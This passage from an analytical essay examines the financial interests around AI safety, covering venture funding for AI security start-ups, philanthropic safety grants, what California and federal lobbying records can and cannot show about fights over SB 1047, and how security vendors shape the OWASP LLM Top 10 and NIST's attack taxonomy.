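a16z also held shares in OpenAI, so it had an interest in both the buyer and the seller. OpenAI did not disclose the price, but made-up figures show how the two interests combine. Suppose a16z owned 10% of Promptfoo and 1% of OpenAI. For every extra $10 million that OpenAI paid, a16z would receive $1 million as a seller, while its OpenAI shares would lose about $100,000 in value. It would want a high price, unlike OpenAI's other shareholders.

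The holdings in OpenAI and Promptfoo matter more to the argument about safety because Midha's 2024 proposals would benefit both companies. Exempting developers from liability for their models would protect OpenAI, and focusing on defending applications would bring customers to Promptfoo.

That shows a16z had a financial stake, but it's weak evidence that the stake motivated its position. A firm that sincerely believes businesses need testing tools and governments should leave models alone will tend to invest in companies that do well if it is right, so its beliefs would explain its investments. a16z also held so many AI companies that almost any rule would have helped some and hurt others. It opposed SB 1047 even though the bill might have meant more work for red-teaming companies. And no one on the podcast in August 2024 could have counted on a sale to OpenAI 19 months later.

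Better evidence that a16z's investments influence its opinions would be a change of opinion soon after an investment, or internal messages about how a policy would affect the portfolio. Without either, the holdings are a reason for a16z to disclose them and for its audience to seek a second opinion.

### How much venture money goes to AI security

Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Almanac* (2026) lists 820 funding rounds for cybersecurity companies in 2025, worth $20.7 billion. It classes 144 of them as AI security, more than in any other category. Most of these companies were young. Seed and Series A rounds made up 126 of the 144 and raised $1.165 billion, about a third of all the cybersecurity money at that stage. Momentum Cyber advises security companies on sales and fundraising, so it benefits if the market looks busy, but it also publishes its categories.

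The money then came in faster. According to Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Mid-Year Market Review* (2026), AI security companies raised $3.0 billion in the first half of 2026, or 40% of all cybersecurity financing. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports the investment firm DataTribe's count of American seed rounds in the third quarter. Most of the AI security companies in that count were working on securing agents.

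PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) uses the widest definition, counting every company building "AI-driven cyber tools". A company that uses AI to spot stolen credit cards would presumably qualify, even if it does nothing to make an AI system safer.

| Count | Rounds covered | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum Cyber, 2025 | All stages | 18% of rounds |
| Momentum Cyber, 2025 | Seed and Series A | 22% of rounds, 34% of dollars |
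| Momentum Cyber, first half of 2026 | All stages | 21% of rounds, 40% of dollars |
| DataTribe (in Zorz), third quarter of 2026 | Seed, United States only | More than a third of rounds |
| PitchBook, 2025 | All stages, any AI-driven security tool | 50.5% of deals |

PitchBook's share of deals for 2025 is almost three times Momentum Cyber's for the same year, mostly because the two count different things. Momentum Cyber's own category is fairly wide too. It includes products that test models or control what they do, but also identity, data protection and automated security operations. In the first half of 2026 it included $250 million for Tenex, $190 million for Armadin and $125 million for Kai, all of which use AI to defend ordinary computer systems. Those three rounds make up 19% of the $3.0 billion. DataTribe puts start-ups that automate security operations in a separate category. (a16z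 had earlier invested in Tenex as well, according to Bloomberg's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026).)

The largest AI security round of the half-year, $600 million for Cyera, is closer to safety tooling, because Momentum Cyber describes Cyera's product as governing what a company's AI can see, access and do. But that one round was a fifth of the $3.0 billion raised for AI security, so the total does not reflect hundreds of start-ups testing chatbots.

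"AI safety" is an even less precise category for totaling investment than "AI security". Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety company. Counting it as one would add the billions of dollars that investors gave it to build and sell Claude, and the total would then mostly measure the cost of making frontier models.

Totals also change between editions. SiliconANGLE's *Record cybersecurity deal activity in 2025 sets aggressive tone for 2026* (2026), a 7 January article on Momentum Cyber's report, gives 734 rounds and $18 billion for 2025, while the almanac gives 820 rounds and $20.7 billion.

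### Large firms buying vendors

Larger security firms buy many of these start-ups. Momentum Cyber counted 29 purchases of AI security companies in the first half of 2026, compared with 10 in all of 2025. CrowdStrike bought SGNL for $740 million, Cisco bought Astrix for $400 million and SailPoint bought Entro for $200 million. All three start-ups manage identities and permissions, increasingly for agents as well as people. Zorz reports that Cyera announced a $1 billion deal for Oasis Security in July, and that Okta said two days later it would buy Permiso. Both deals were aimed at securing agents.

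The figure of 10 for 2025 is probably too low, again because of how AI security is defined. Momentum Cyber put three purchases of start-ups that sold protection for AI systems, worth $1.14 billion in total, in other categories. It lists Palo Alto Networks' $700 million purchase of Protect AI under security operations, CrowdStrike's $260 million purchase of Pangea under application security, and F5's $180 million purchase of CalypsoAI under risk and compliance. Check Point's $300 million purchase of Lakera did count as AI security. Lakera and CalypsoAI, two of the earliest vendors, were bought five days apart in September 2025.

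The prospect of a sale affects what founders build. Large security firms buy start-ups to fill gaps in their platforms, so a founder who hopes to sell has reason to find out what those gaps are. Investors also want to see revenue early. Zorz reports that the rule of thumb for raising a Series A was once about $1 million in annual recurring revenue, and that DataTribe now puts the revenue needed for a strong Series A closer to $3 million. A company whose tool addresses a danger that no customer will pay to reduce would struggle to reach either figure, even if the tool were excellent.

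### What philanthropists give

Researchers who want to work on such a danger can look for a grant. The largest source is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people and helping new organisations start) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

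Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each of the main funders gives. Manifund describes many of the figures as best guesses from public information. It also runs a grants platform and appears in its own list.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
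| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly advises other donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Also invests for profit in its areas of interest |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Pools money from more than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn's money, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's money |

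With the smaller funders in the bulletin included, the 2025 column comes to about $570 million and the 2026 column to about $1.85 billion. Both sums count some money twice. For example, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Adding what research groups received to what donors gave would also count money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes money that FAR.AI, a research group, got from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, which would appear in both figures.

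Coefficient Giving puts its AI safety funding for 2025 at $351 million, while Manifund puts it at $409 million. Manifund added up the public grants lists of two Coefficient Giving funds. The $85 million from one fund is for global catastrophic risks in general, so it may include work that has little to do with AI. The public lists also omit Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million in 2026 to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

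### Why the totals don't compare

The $351 million from Coefficient Giving and the $1.165 billion in early venture money measure different things, so they don't show that the market outspends charity by three to one.

A grant pays for work, and the donor doesn't get the money back. A venture round buys part of a company, which may spend the money on engineers but also on salespeople and advertising. The company can later hire more engineers with its revenue, which wouldn't appear in any funding total. A total can also count money before it is spent. Coefficient Giving's $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, covers three years, or about $23 million a year, but a total of commitments can count all of it in the year of the decision. Start-ups also spend the money from a round over several years, at whatever speed they choose.

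Both totals also leave out a lot of safety work, including what frontier developers spend on their own safety researchers and what governments spend on bodies like AISI. Manifund's table also omits the chip maker Nvidia, which committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of agents.

Even with these problems, the totals show that researchers can get funding to study risks that have no paying customers. Philanthropic giving is smaller than venture investment in AI security, but it was still at least several hundred million dollars in 2025 and is on course to more than double in 2026.

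### The donors' interests

Donors don't expect a profit from their grants, but some have invested in AI companies. In 2021 Anthropic announced its first large funding round, led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). People who paid for research on the dangers of AI therefore also owned part of a company that markets itself on safety. Their shares might have become more valuable under rules that a careful, well-funded developer could meet more easily than its competitors. a16z had the same kind of stake, and this one is no better as evidence of motive, since Tallinn and Moskovitz may have invested in Anthropic because they were worried about AI.

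Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving tried to deal with the problem in October 2026. It said that by default, it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that nobody can say their policy grants serve their investments. This removes the direct financial interest, but a weaker one could remain because Coefficient Giving also makes grants to that charity. If it gave $100 million in shares instead of a $100 million grant it would have made anyway, it could spend the grant money on other causes, so it would still benefit if the shares rose before it gave them away.

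The OpenAI Foundation can't offer the same assurance as long as its wealth consists largely of OpenAI shares. Its programme on "AI resilience" covers biological and cyber threats, model safety and effects on young people. It said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list, according to Manifund. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether any of the money goes to people who might criticise OpenAI. Astralis has gone furthest to avoid such ties, taking no money from major AI companies or their employees.

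Donors can also influence laws through the organisations they support. Open Philanthropy gave $10 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047. The money helped to build a group that Wiener's office thought worth consulting, and the bill's supporters might have been weaker without it. But funding a research centre is different from commissioning a bill, and the public record of the dispute contains no instruction from the donor about the text. Critics who infer one from the grant go beyond the evidence, as do those who infer a16z's motives from its portfolio.

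Open Philanthropy has supported the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters in newsrooms. The donor has helped decide that there will be a reporter on the subject, although editors decide what to print. The Future of Life Institute, which pays people who make videos and other media about AI safety, is more specific about the topics it wants covered. Manifund reports that the institute gives priority to the industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced systems, and loss of control. Viewers of these videos need to know who funded them for the same reason that a16z's listeners did.

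A donor's preferences can affect research directly. In 2024, evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave) took 68% of the technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had on record. Grants are added to that record late, and one large programme can dominate a year, so the share may not hold. Still, researchers seeking funding that year could see what the biggest donor was supporting. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find founders for new AI safety organisations. It automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so a plan to test hiring software for bias would be turned down regardless of its quality.

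Coefficient Giving says that powerful AI may arrive within a few years and that it wants to fund work on the most important and neglected problems. It also expects to keep refusing many good proposals. This reasoning is sound if its view of the risks is right. It has at least published its criterion, whereas a vendor has no reason to publicly list the dangers it chose not to sell protection against.

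Grantees' public statements can also affect their funding. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher over public statements that it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The organisation that runs its grant rounds also said that it would not recommend funding work likely to inflame public discussion of AI. The same policy rules out funding calls to violence, which few people would want a charity to support. Whether work is likely to "inflame" discussion is a matter of judgement, however, and a grantee who needs the next grant may be careful about what they say.

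That caution would matter less if there were many donors to choose from. By Manifund's rough figures, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the money in 2025. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026, although Moskovitz now also pays for part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of its giving across all causes, more than double the previous year's amount. A start-up can usually try dozens of other venture firms after one rejects it, but a research group has far fewer alternatives to Coefficient Giving.

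## What lobbying records show and cannot show

Many of the investors and companies in this dispute also pay lobbyists, and California and the federal government require them to report part of what they spend. These reports are useful for judging how hard a company fought SB 1047, but people often infer more from the totals than the reporting rules justify.

### Two sets of rules

In California, an organisation that employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm must file a quarterly report that gives its total payments and lists the bills it lobbied on. It doesn't have to report how much it spent on each bill (CalMatters, 2024). The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), the state's guide for filers, includes a sample form in which an invented association pays a firm $9,000 for work on three bills. The form doesn't show whether $3,000 went to each bill or nearly all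 the money went to one.

The list of bills in a filing also doesn't show which side the filer was on. California Target Book's *SB 1327* (2024) collects the filings that mention that bill, which would have charged large technology platforms a fee to support local news. Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for local newspapers, and Amazon, which would have had to pay the fee, both give only the bill's number. Lists can also be out of date. Amazon's report for the last quarter of 2024 includes SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed before the quarter began, although the manual tells filers to leave out dead bills.

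Federal reports are also quarterly. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), they must describe the specific issues, with more than a bill number, and name the chambers of Congress and the agencies that the lobbyists contacted. They again give the money as a single total, which the filer estimates in good faith and rounds to the nearest $10,000, so a lobbying firm that earned $5,700 from a client reports $10,000.

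| | California | Federal |
|---|---|---|
| Money | One total per quarter | One rounded total per quarter |
| Sum for each bill | No | No |
| Subject | Bills, or a description of them | Specific issues, with bill numbers |
| Adverts urging the public to contact officials | Count towards the total | Media fees usually don't count |
| Who must report | Anyone with a lobbyist or lobbying firm, or who spends $5,000 in a quarter | Organisations with their own lobbyists that spend over $16,000 in a quarter, and firms paid over $3,500 by a client |

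The table includes the word "usually" because organisations may instead report under definitions from tax law. Those that do include lobbying of state officials and appeals to the public in their federal totals, so two companies' federal totals can cover different activities.

Both systems record public persuasion poorly. The federal law, as quoted in the U.S. Senate's *Definitions*, excludes speeches, articles and broadcasts from "lobbying contacts". It also excludes testimony to Congress and replies to an agency's public request for comments, such as the one NIST issued about AI agents. California's rules are broader. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Other Payments to Influence Fact Sheet* (2016) tells filers to include campaigns that urge people to contact officials, and to name anyone they paid $2,500 or more.

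On 6 June 2024, a16z posted *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), a podcast episode explaining the bill to "the tech community". If the bill had been in Congress, the episode would not have counted as a lobbying contact. In California, it might have counted as lobbying if the speakers urged listeners to contact legislators, but the lobbying report would then give only the episode's production cost, which has little to do with how many people it persuaded.

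### Google's $10.7 million

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, the quarter in which the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. It had averaged about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). Google had publicly opposed SB 1047, so a reader could easily assume that the extra money went toward defeating it.

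But Google's report covers more than 30 bills, and most of the money went to two associations that were fighting journalism bills. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) got $7 million from Google, and the California Taxpayers Association got $2.75 million. CalMatters found that the two groups spent $9.7 million on media consultants and ran advertisements against two journalism bills, SB 1327 and AB 886. The amount at stake was large enough to explain this, since Steve Glazer, the state senator who wrote SB 1327, estimated that it would have raised $500 million a year from the platforms.

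The associations' filings fit that account. The Taxpayers Association listed both journalism bills that quarter but not SB 1047. CCIA listed SB 1047 along with 24 other bills, so some of the money Google gave it may have gone towards opposing SB 1047.

Apart from its payments to the associations, Google spent about $950,000 on lobbying in the state. That is roughly the most it could have spent on SB 1047, unless the associations also used some of its money against the bill. Attributing the whole $10.7 million to SB 1047 would therefore overstate Google's spending on the bill at least elevenfold. There is no reason to think Google divided the $950,000 equally among bills, but an equal split among 30 would be about $32,000 each.

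Wiener also thought Google had focused its lobbying more on the journalism bills. He told reporters that its effort against SB 1047 "was not a tidal wave of activity" and was "much more online and on social media". His remark is fairly credible, because he had just lost his bill and had no obvious reason to play down a powerful opponent's part in the defeat. But he couldn't have seen everything, and Google also reported lobbying the governor's office.

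CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) later described the $10 million as money Google spent "to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism". Google did oppose both, but this description suggests that a much larger share went to AI than the payments support. Adding the total in Google's report to the totals in the two associations' reports would also be a mistake, since it would count the $9.7 million twice.

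The records are more informative when a client hires a firm for one job. In the same quarter, Amazon paid Carter, Wetch & Associates $30,000, and the firm listed only SB 1327, so we can assign the payment to that bill. Amazon also paid Ballard Partners $60,000 for work on alcohol policy and six bills, including SB 1327 and SB 1047, and we can't tell how much went to each.

### What a16z spent

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group very critical of a16z, reports that a16z paid Axiom Advisors $129,750 in 2023–24 to lobby against SB 1047. The sum may cover other bills too, since California lobbying firms report one figure per client. Even if all of it went toward opposing SB 1047, it is just over 1% of what Google spent on lobbying in a single quarter.

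a16z was nonetheless one of the bill's most prominent opponents. It made its case largely through interviews and a long public letter, and the legislature changed five things that the letter had criticised. It would be a mistake to infer from the lobbying fees that a16z was a minor participant, or that Google was a hundred times more influential.

In a passage about cryptocurrency companies, CalMatters reports that a16z spent $300,000 on lobbying in California in 2025, a record for the firm. The Revolving Door Project counts $360,000 in payments to Axiom since the start of 2025 and describes them as lobbying on AI, including against SB 53. The periods differ, but the two figures presumably include much of the same money. a16z invests in both industries, and a quarterly total can't show how it divided its lobbying between them.

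A list of a16z's registered lobbyists can mislead because it may include fundraisers. Fortune's *A surprising number of lobbyists are pulling strings for Silicon Valley* (2023) explains that people who raise money from California's public pension funds must register as lobbyists. One of them was a16z's head of investor relations, whose job was to find investors.

a16z spent $6.24 million on lobbying in Washington from 2023 to 2025 and $660,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project.

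These figures, too, cover more than AI. Congress.wiki's *A16Z Capital Management LLC fka AH Capital Management LLC*, a summary of the firm's federal filings, emphasises digital-asset regulation, money-laundering rules and tax. In the first quarter of 2025, a16z also lobbied on open-source AI and the annual defence bill.

In the first quarter of 2026, a16z also paid five outside lobbying firms a total of $385,000. An organisation with its own lobbyists has to include such fees in its total, so the $660,000 should already include them. Adding the two figures would count the fees twice and give a total above $1 million.

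It is hard to trace any of this money to a result. a16z paid a lobbyist $50,000 to work on New York's RAISE Act, and the Revolving Door Project says the state "significantly narrowed" the law after lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others. As with SB 1047, several organisations were asking for changes at once, so the fee doesn't show whether a16z's request led to the changes.

Spending totals also don't measure access to officials. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that top White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress regularly call Collin McCune, a16z's chief lobbyist in Washington, before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that could affect AI companies. These calls add almost nothing to a16z's quarterly total, which would be the same whether officials followed McCune's advice or ignored it.

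a16z's money also does not always support one position. Build American AI, part of a political network that a16z helps fund, publicly supported SB 315, the Illinois law requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. The American Innovators Network, a coalition that a16z leads with Y Combinator, criticised the law. A journalist at Puck suggested that a16z was trying "to hedge its bets".

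### What vendors ask for

A small vendor can lobby in Washington without appearing in the federal records. The law counts someone as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. The founder of a start-up could spend twelve working days in a quarter talking to congressional staff without having to register. Most security vendors don't appear in the records, but this is weak evidence that they stay out of politics.

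HiddenLayer, a Texas company that sells protection for AI models, does appear in lobbying records. According to Congress.wiki, it spent about $190,000 on federal lobbying through early 2026. It sought AI security provisions in the 2026 spending bills for the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense, and lobbied on an AI risk management framework. Both would help its business, since a spending bill can give an agency money to buy such protection, and a framework can lead other organisations to decide they need it.

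Scale AI has spent far more on lobbying, but safety tooling is only part of its business. It mainly prepares data for AI systems, and its customers include the Defense Department. When it registered to lobby, it said its purpose was to ensure "safe implementation of artificial intelligence" through governance, data infrastructure and "test & evaluation processes" (ProPublica, *Lobbying by Scale AI, Inc*). An agency that accepted this definition would have reason to buy what Scale AI sells.

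By late summer 2026, Scale AI had spent $3.15 million on lobbying over four quarters and had 38 active lobbyists, according to Legis1, a lobbying tracker. Over five years it had listed defence as a subject 60 times, science and technology 28 times, and intelligence and surveillance 25 times. Meta owns 49% of the company, so some of Scale AI's lobbying may serve interests that a typical vendor doesn't have.

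Both companies' lobbying records suggest that they were seeking government customers. Neither company reported opposing a law on catastrophic risk, and a requirement to test AI systems could well include tests for catastrophic risks. But two companies are a very small sample, and federal reports would not normally cover lobbying on a state bill such as SB 1047. The filings are better evidence of what vendors want to sell than of which laws they want to stop.

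Scale AI's registration is also a clear example of a company promoting its own idea of safety to officials. It doesn't show that officials adopted the idea or that anyone's research changed as a result.

### Frontier developers and advocates of regulation

Anthropic negotiated changes to SB 1047 in 2024, and Wiener adopted several of them, but the company first reported spending on lobbying in California in 2025, according to CalMatters. Anyone relying on the state's records for 2024 would therefore miss one of the few organisations whose requests we can match to changes in the bill. A detailed letter costs little money to write, and Anthropic's support was useful to Wiener because most of the industry opposed him.

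The table compares its later spending with that of other companies. The federal figures are from Axios' *Meta outspends other tech giants in Q1 lobbying* (2025).

| | California, all of 2025 | Federal, first quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least $4.6 million | $8 million |
| Google | More than $3.5 million | $3 million |
| a16z | $300,000 | $650,000 |
| Anthropic | More than $200,000 | $360,000 |
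| OpenAI | More than $155,000 | $560,000 |

Anthropic's federal lobbying in that quarter covered export controls on AI, national security and procurement standards. A company worried about catastrophe might support export controls to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile actors, but the controls also hold back Chinese competitors, and procurement standards affect who can sell to the government. By the test we applied to Scale AI, Anthropic too was lobbying on matters that could bring it business. We can't determine either company's motive from the subjects it lobbied on.

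The non-profits that supported SB 1047, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode, are subject to the same rules, and their reports would omit the same kinds of influence. Reported lobbying spending in California includes the pay of employees who spend at least 10% of a month trying to influence legislation, and time spent preparing and giving testimony counts. But an open letter from well-known researchers may cost nothing and never appear in a report, even if legislators find it more persuasive than a paid lobbyist.

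Two California bills on AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) show both kinds of gap. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) compares the lobbying spending that groups on different sides reported for the first half of 2025. Each group's total also includes spending on other bills.

| Group | Reported lobbying |
|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress and TechNet | Nearly $200,000 each |
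| Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety | Over $94,000 |
| CCIA | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 |
| Tech Oversight California, a critic of large technology companies | $1,500 |

The American Innovators Network then spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 digital adverts about California politics, including over two dozen against the stricter companion bill, AB 1064. Lima-Strong found the adverts in Meta's public library of political adverts before the state's lobbying reports for that quarter were available. Unlike those reports, the adverts also show what the network argued, which was that the bill would "hurt classrooms".

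Donors with interests of their own also helped pay for that reporting. Lima-Strong's article discloses a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Open Philanthropy has supported, and notes that the Omidyar Network funds both its publisher and the parent organisation of Tech Oversight California. Readers can take those interests into account and check the figures in the public records they come from.

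### Totals for AI lobbying

Lobbying firms in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). They earned $37.2 million of this in the fourth quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending.

The growth is probably real, but "AI lobbying" is hard to measure for the same reason that Google's spending on SB 1047 is. If a client pays a firm $80,000 to lobby on AI and cryptocurrency, someone compiling a total could count all of it as AI, or half. Congress.wiki divides each filing's money equally among its issues, which is consistent but may be far from how the lobbyists spent their time. The category also doesn't show whether the lobbying concerned safety. It can include a request for a defence contract, a dispute over copyright, and an attempt to block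 a law on catastrophic risk.

### Election spending

Companies can also spend money on elections, often much more than they spend on lobbying. In July 2025 Meta put $20 million into its own committee to support California candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. It spent nearly $30 million on influencing the state's politics that year, of which only about $4.6 million went to lobbying. Companies also donate to non-profits at the request of politicians. In June 2025 Google gave $10,000 at the request of Wiener, who was then carrying SB 53, a bill that would apply to Google.

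The AI industry's main national political group in the 2026 midterms was Leading the Future, a super PAC that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By April it had over $51 million on hand, after a16z founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). It supports candidates from both parties who oppose strict AI regulation.

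The Revolving Door Project puts a16z's own donations to Leading the Future at $50 million, about 385 times what the firm paid Axiom to lobby against SB 1047. By July 2026 a16z had also given $47.5 million to a group of cryptocurrency super PACs for the same elections. Election records, unlike lobbying reports, list a16z's money by recipient, so readers can separate the cryptocurrency donations from those for AI.

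## How vendors' categories enter standards and official language

A company can influence what counts as AI safety without lobbying or donating, by helping to write the lists of risks that other businesses test for. In principle this takes four steps:

1. A vendor sells protection against a problem and promotes a name for it.
2. An industry body puts the name on a list of important risks.
3. Buyers ask their suppliers, sometimes in contracts, to show that they have dealt with each item on the list.
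4. Testers organise their work under the list's headings, and clients and auditors judge the work by how well it covers them.

Suppose a bank hires a firm to test its chatbot against a list of ten risks. The testers find no problems, so the bank launches the chatbot. If it gives worse mortgage advice to people with foreign names, and the list doesn't cover that, the testers may never have checked for it. That risk could be left off the list without anyone planning it.

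The last step, in which vendors use a standard list's categories in their work for customers, is the easiest to observe. SecureLayer7, which tests software for weaknesses, picks the categories from the OWASP Top 10, a well-known industry list, that apply to a client's system. It runs prepared attacks for each category, then builds more by hand wherever one partly succeeds. Its report has notes on each category "so an auditor can see which risks were covered". *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a guide to the same list by the security company CrowdStrike, uses the official names so that customers can match them to their own controls and risk registers. Contracts are harder to study because companies seldom publish them.

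SecureLayer7 calls the list "the floor for what to think about", so it doesn't regard the ten categories as complete. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly says on Microsoft's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that standards take an organisation 80 or 90% of the way, and that it should then deal with any important dangers they miss. But if a client wants a report on the ten categories, the tester has little reason to spend the fee on testing for anything else.

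### OWASP's ten risks

The list that both firms use comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. The list ranks the security risks of software built on large language models (LLMs), such as chatbots and agents. The first edition came out in 2023 and the third in August 2026.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Rank, 2025 edition | Rank, 2026 edition |
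|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An input makes the model behave in ways its developer did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system exposes confidential data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | A model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, and does damage | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A component from outside is faulty or malicious | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model | 4 | 5 |
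| Unbounded consumption | Someone runs up large computing costs or slows the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | A person or program acts on false output | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Instructions meant to stay hidden leak out | 7 (under a narrower name) | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | The system's method of storing and finding documents has flaws | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

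Security vendors are closely involved in the project. Its founder, Steve Wilson, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. In November 2024, OWASP (2024) announced a sponsorship programme alongside the 2025 edition. The eleven inaugural sponsors included HiddenLayer, Lakera, Palo Alto Networks and PromptArmor, and nearly all sold security products. OWASP told prospective sponsors that sponsorship would enhance their reputation as a "thought leader", while describing the project as "industry-neutral". F5, which had bought the vendor CalypsoAI, joined the sponsors in 2026.

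Sponsorship can't explain why prompt injection ranks first, because it already ranked first in 2023, before the sponsorship programme existed. Vendors could have influenced the list in other ways. One vendor, Prompt Security, says it supported the project from the start, and contributors chose the entries partly by voting. To measure vendors' influence, outsiders would need to know how many voters worked for them, but OWASP's announcements don't break down the voters by employer.

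The 2026 edition provides a better test because OWASP compared the vote with recorded incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. Voters ranked prompt injection first and misinformation near the bottom. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have fallen outside the top ten and misinformation would have ranked near the top.

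The weights matter a lot when the two sources disagree this much. Suppose prompt injection gets 10 out of 10 from the vote and 1 from the incidents, and misinformation gets 2 and 9 (these scores are invented). OWASP's weights would give prompt injection 7.75 and misinformation 3.75, while equal weights would give both 5.5.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation for the low number of injection incidents, which is that security teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, since a company that blocks an attack has nothing to report. But the count would also be low if the danger were smaller than practitioners think. Comparing companies with strong and weak defences would help to decide between these explanations, because attackers should succeed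 much more often against weak defences if OWASP is right.

The voters' preference may reflect the market, whose most crowded segment is protecting prompts and other runtime data. It may also reflect the training of security staff, who learn to look for attackers, because misinformation usually doesn't involve one. However, OWASP advises developers to assume that some prompt injection attacks will get through and to restrict what the model can do when they succeed. That advice is awkward for vendors selling a filter as a complete solution and more useful to those that manage agents' permissions, including some of the new sponsors.

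OWASP (2026) presents its list as a guide to security risks in applications and doesn't claim to define AI safety. The list covers more than defence against attackers, because it includes misinformation and excessive agency, which can cause harm without an attack. It has no separate heading for discrimination or for helping a user build a weapon.

The names then appear in other documents. An appendix to the 2026 edition of OWASP's list maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so a company that organises its compliance work around NIST can add OWASP's categories without starting again. OWASP (2026) announced an expanded directory of security products alongside the list. A buyer can therefore go to the same organisation for the names of the risks and for the names of companies that sell protection.

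Old names can also stay in use after the list changes. CrowdStrike's guide covers version 1.1, although two editions have followed it. The numbers are even less stable, since "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 one. A contract that requires tests for "LLM06" without giving the year could lead the supplier to test for the wrong risk.

### NIST's taxonomy of attacks

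Vendor employees have also helped to write a US government document, NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2, which classifies attacks on machine-learning systems and defines the terms for them. The edition that NIST labels 2023, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), has four authors. Two of them, Hyrum Anderson and Alie Fordyce, worked for Robust Intelligence, a vendor that sold protection for AI models. The company offered the document on its own website as Robust Intelligence's *Adversarial ML Taxonomy* and described it as "co-authored by Robust Intelligence and Northeastern University".

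Cisco later bought Robust Intelligence, and the March 2025 edition lists Anderson and Fordyce as Cisco employees. It adds two authors, one each from the British and American AI institutes, so the vendor's share of authors fell from half to a third. Anderson and Fordyce wrote on Cisco's blog that the company helps with shared standards because they give people better ways to classify new techniques and lead to "more informed standards and policies". Cisco sells products that detect many of the attacks in the taxonomy.

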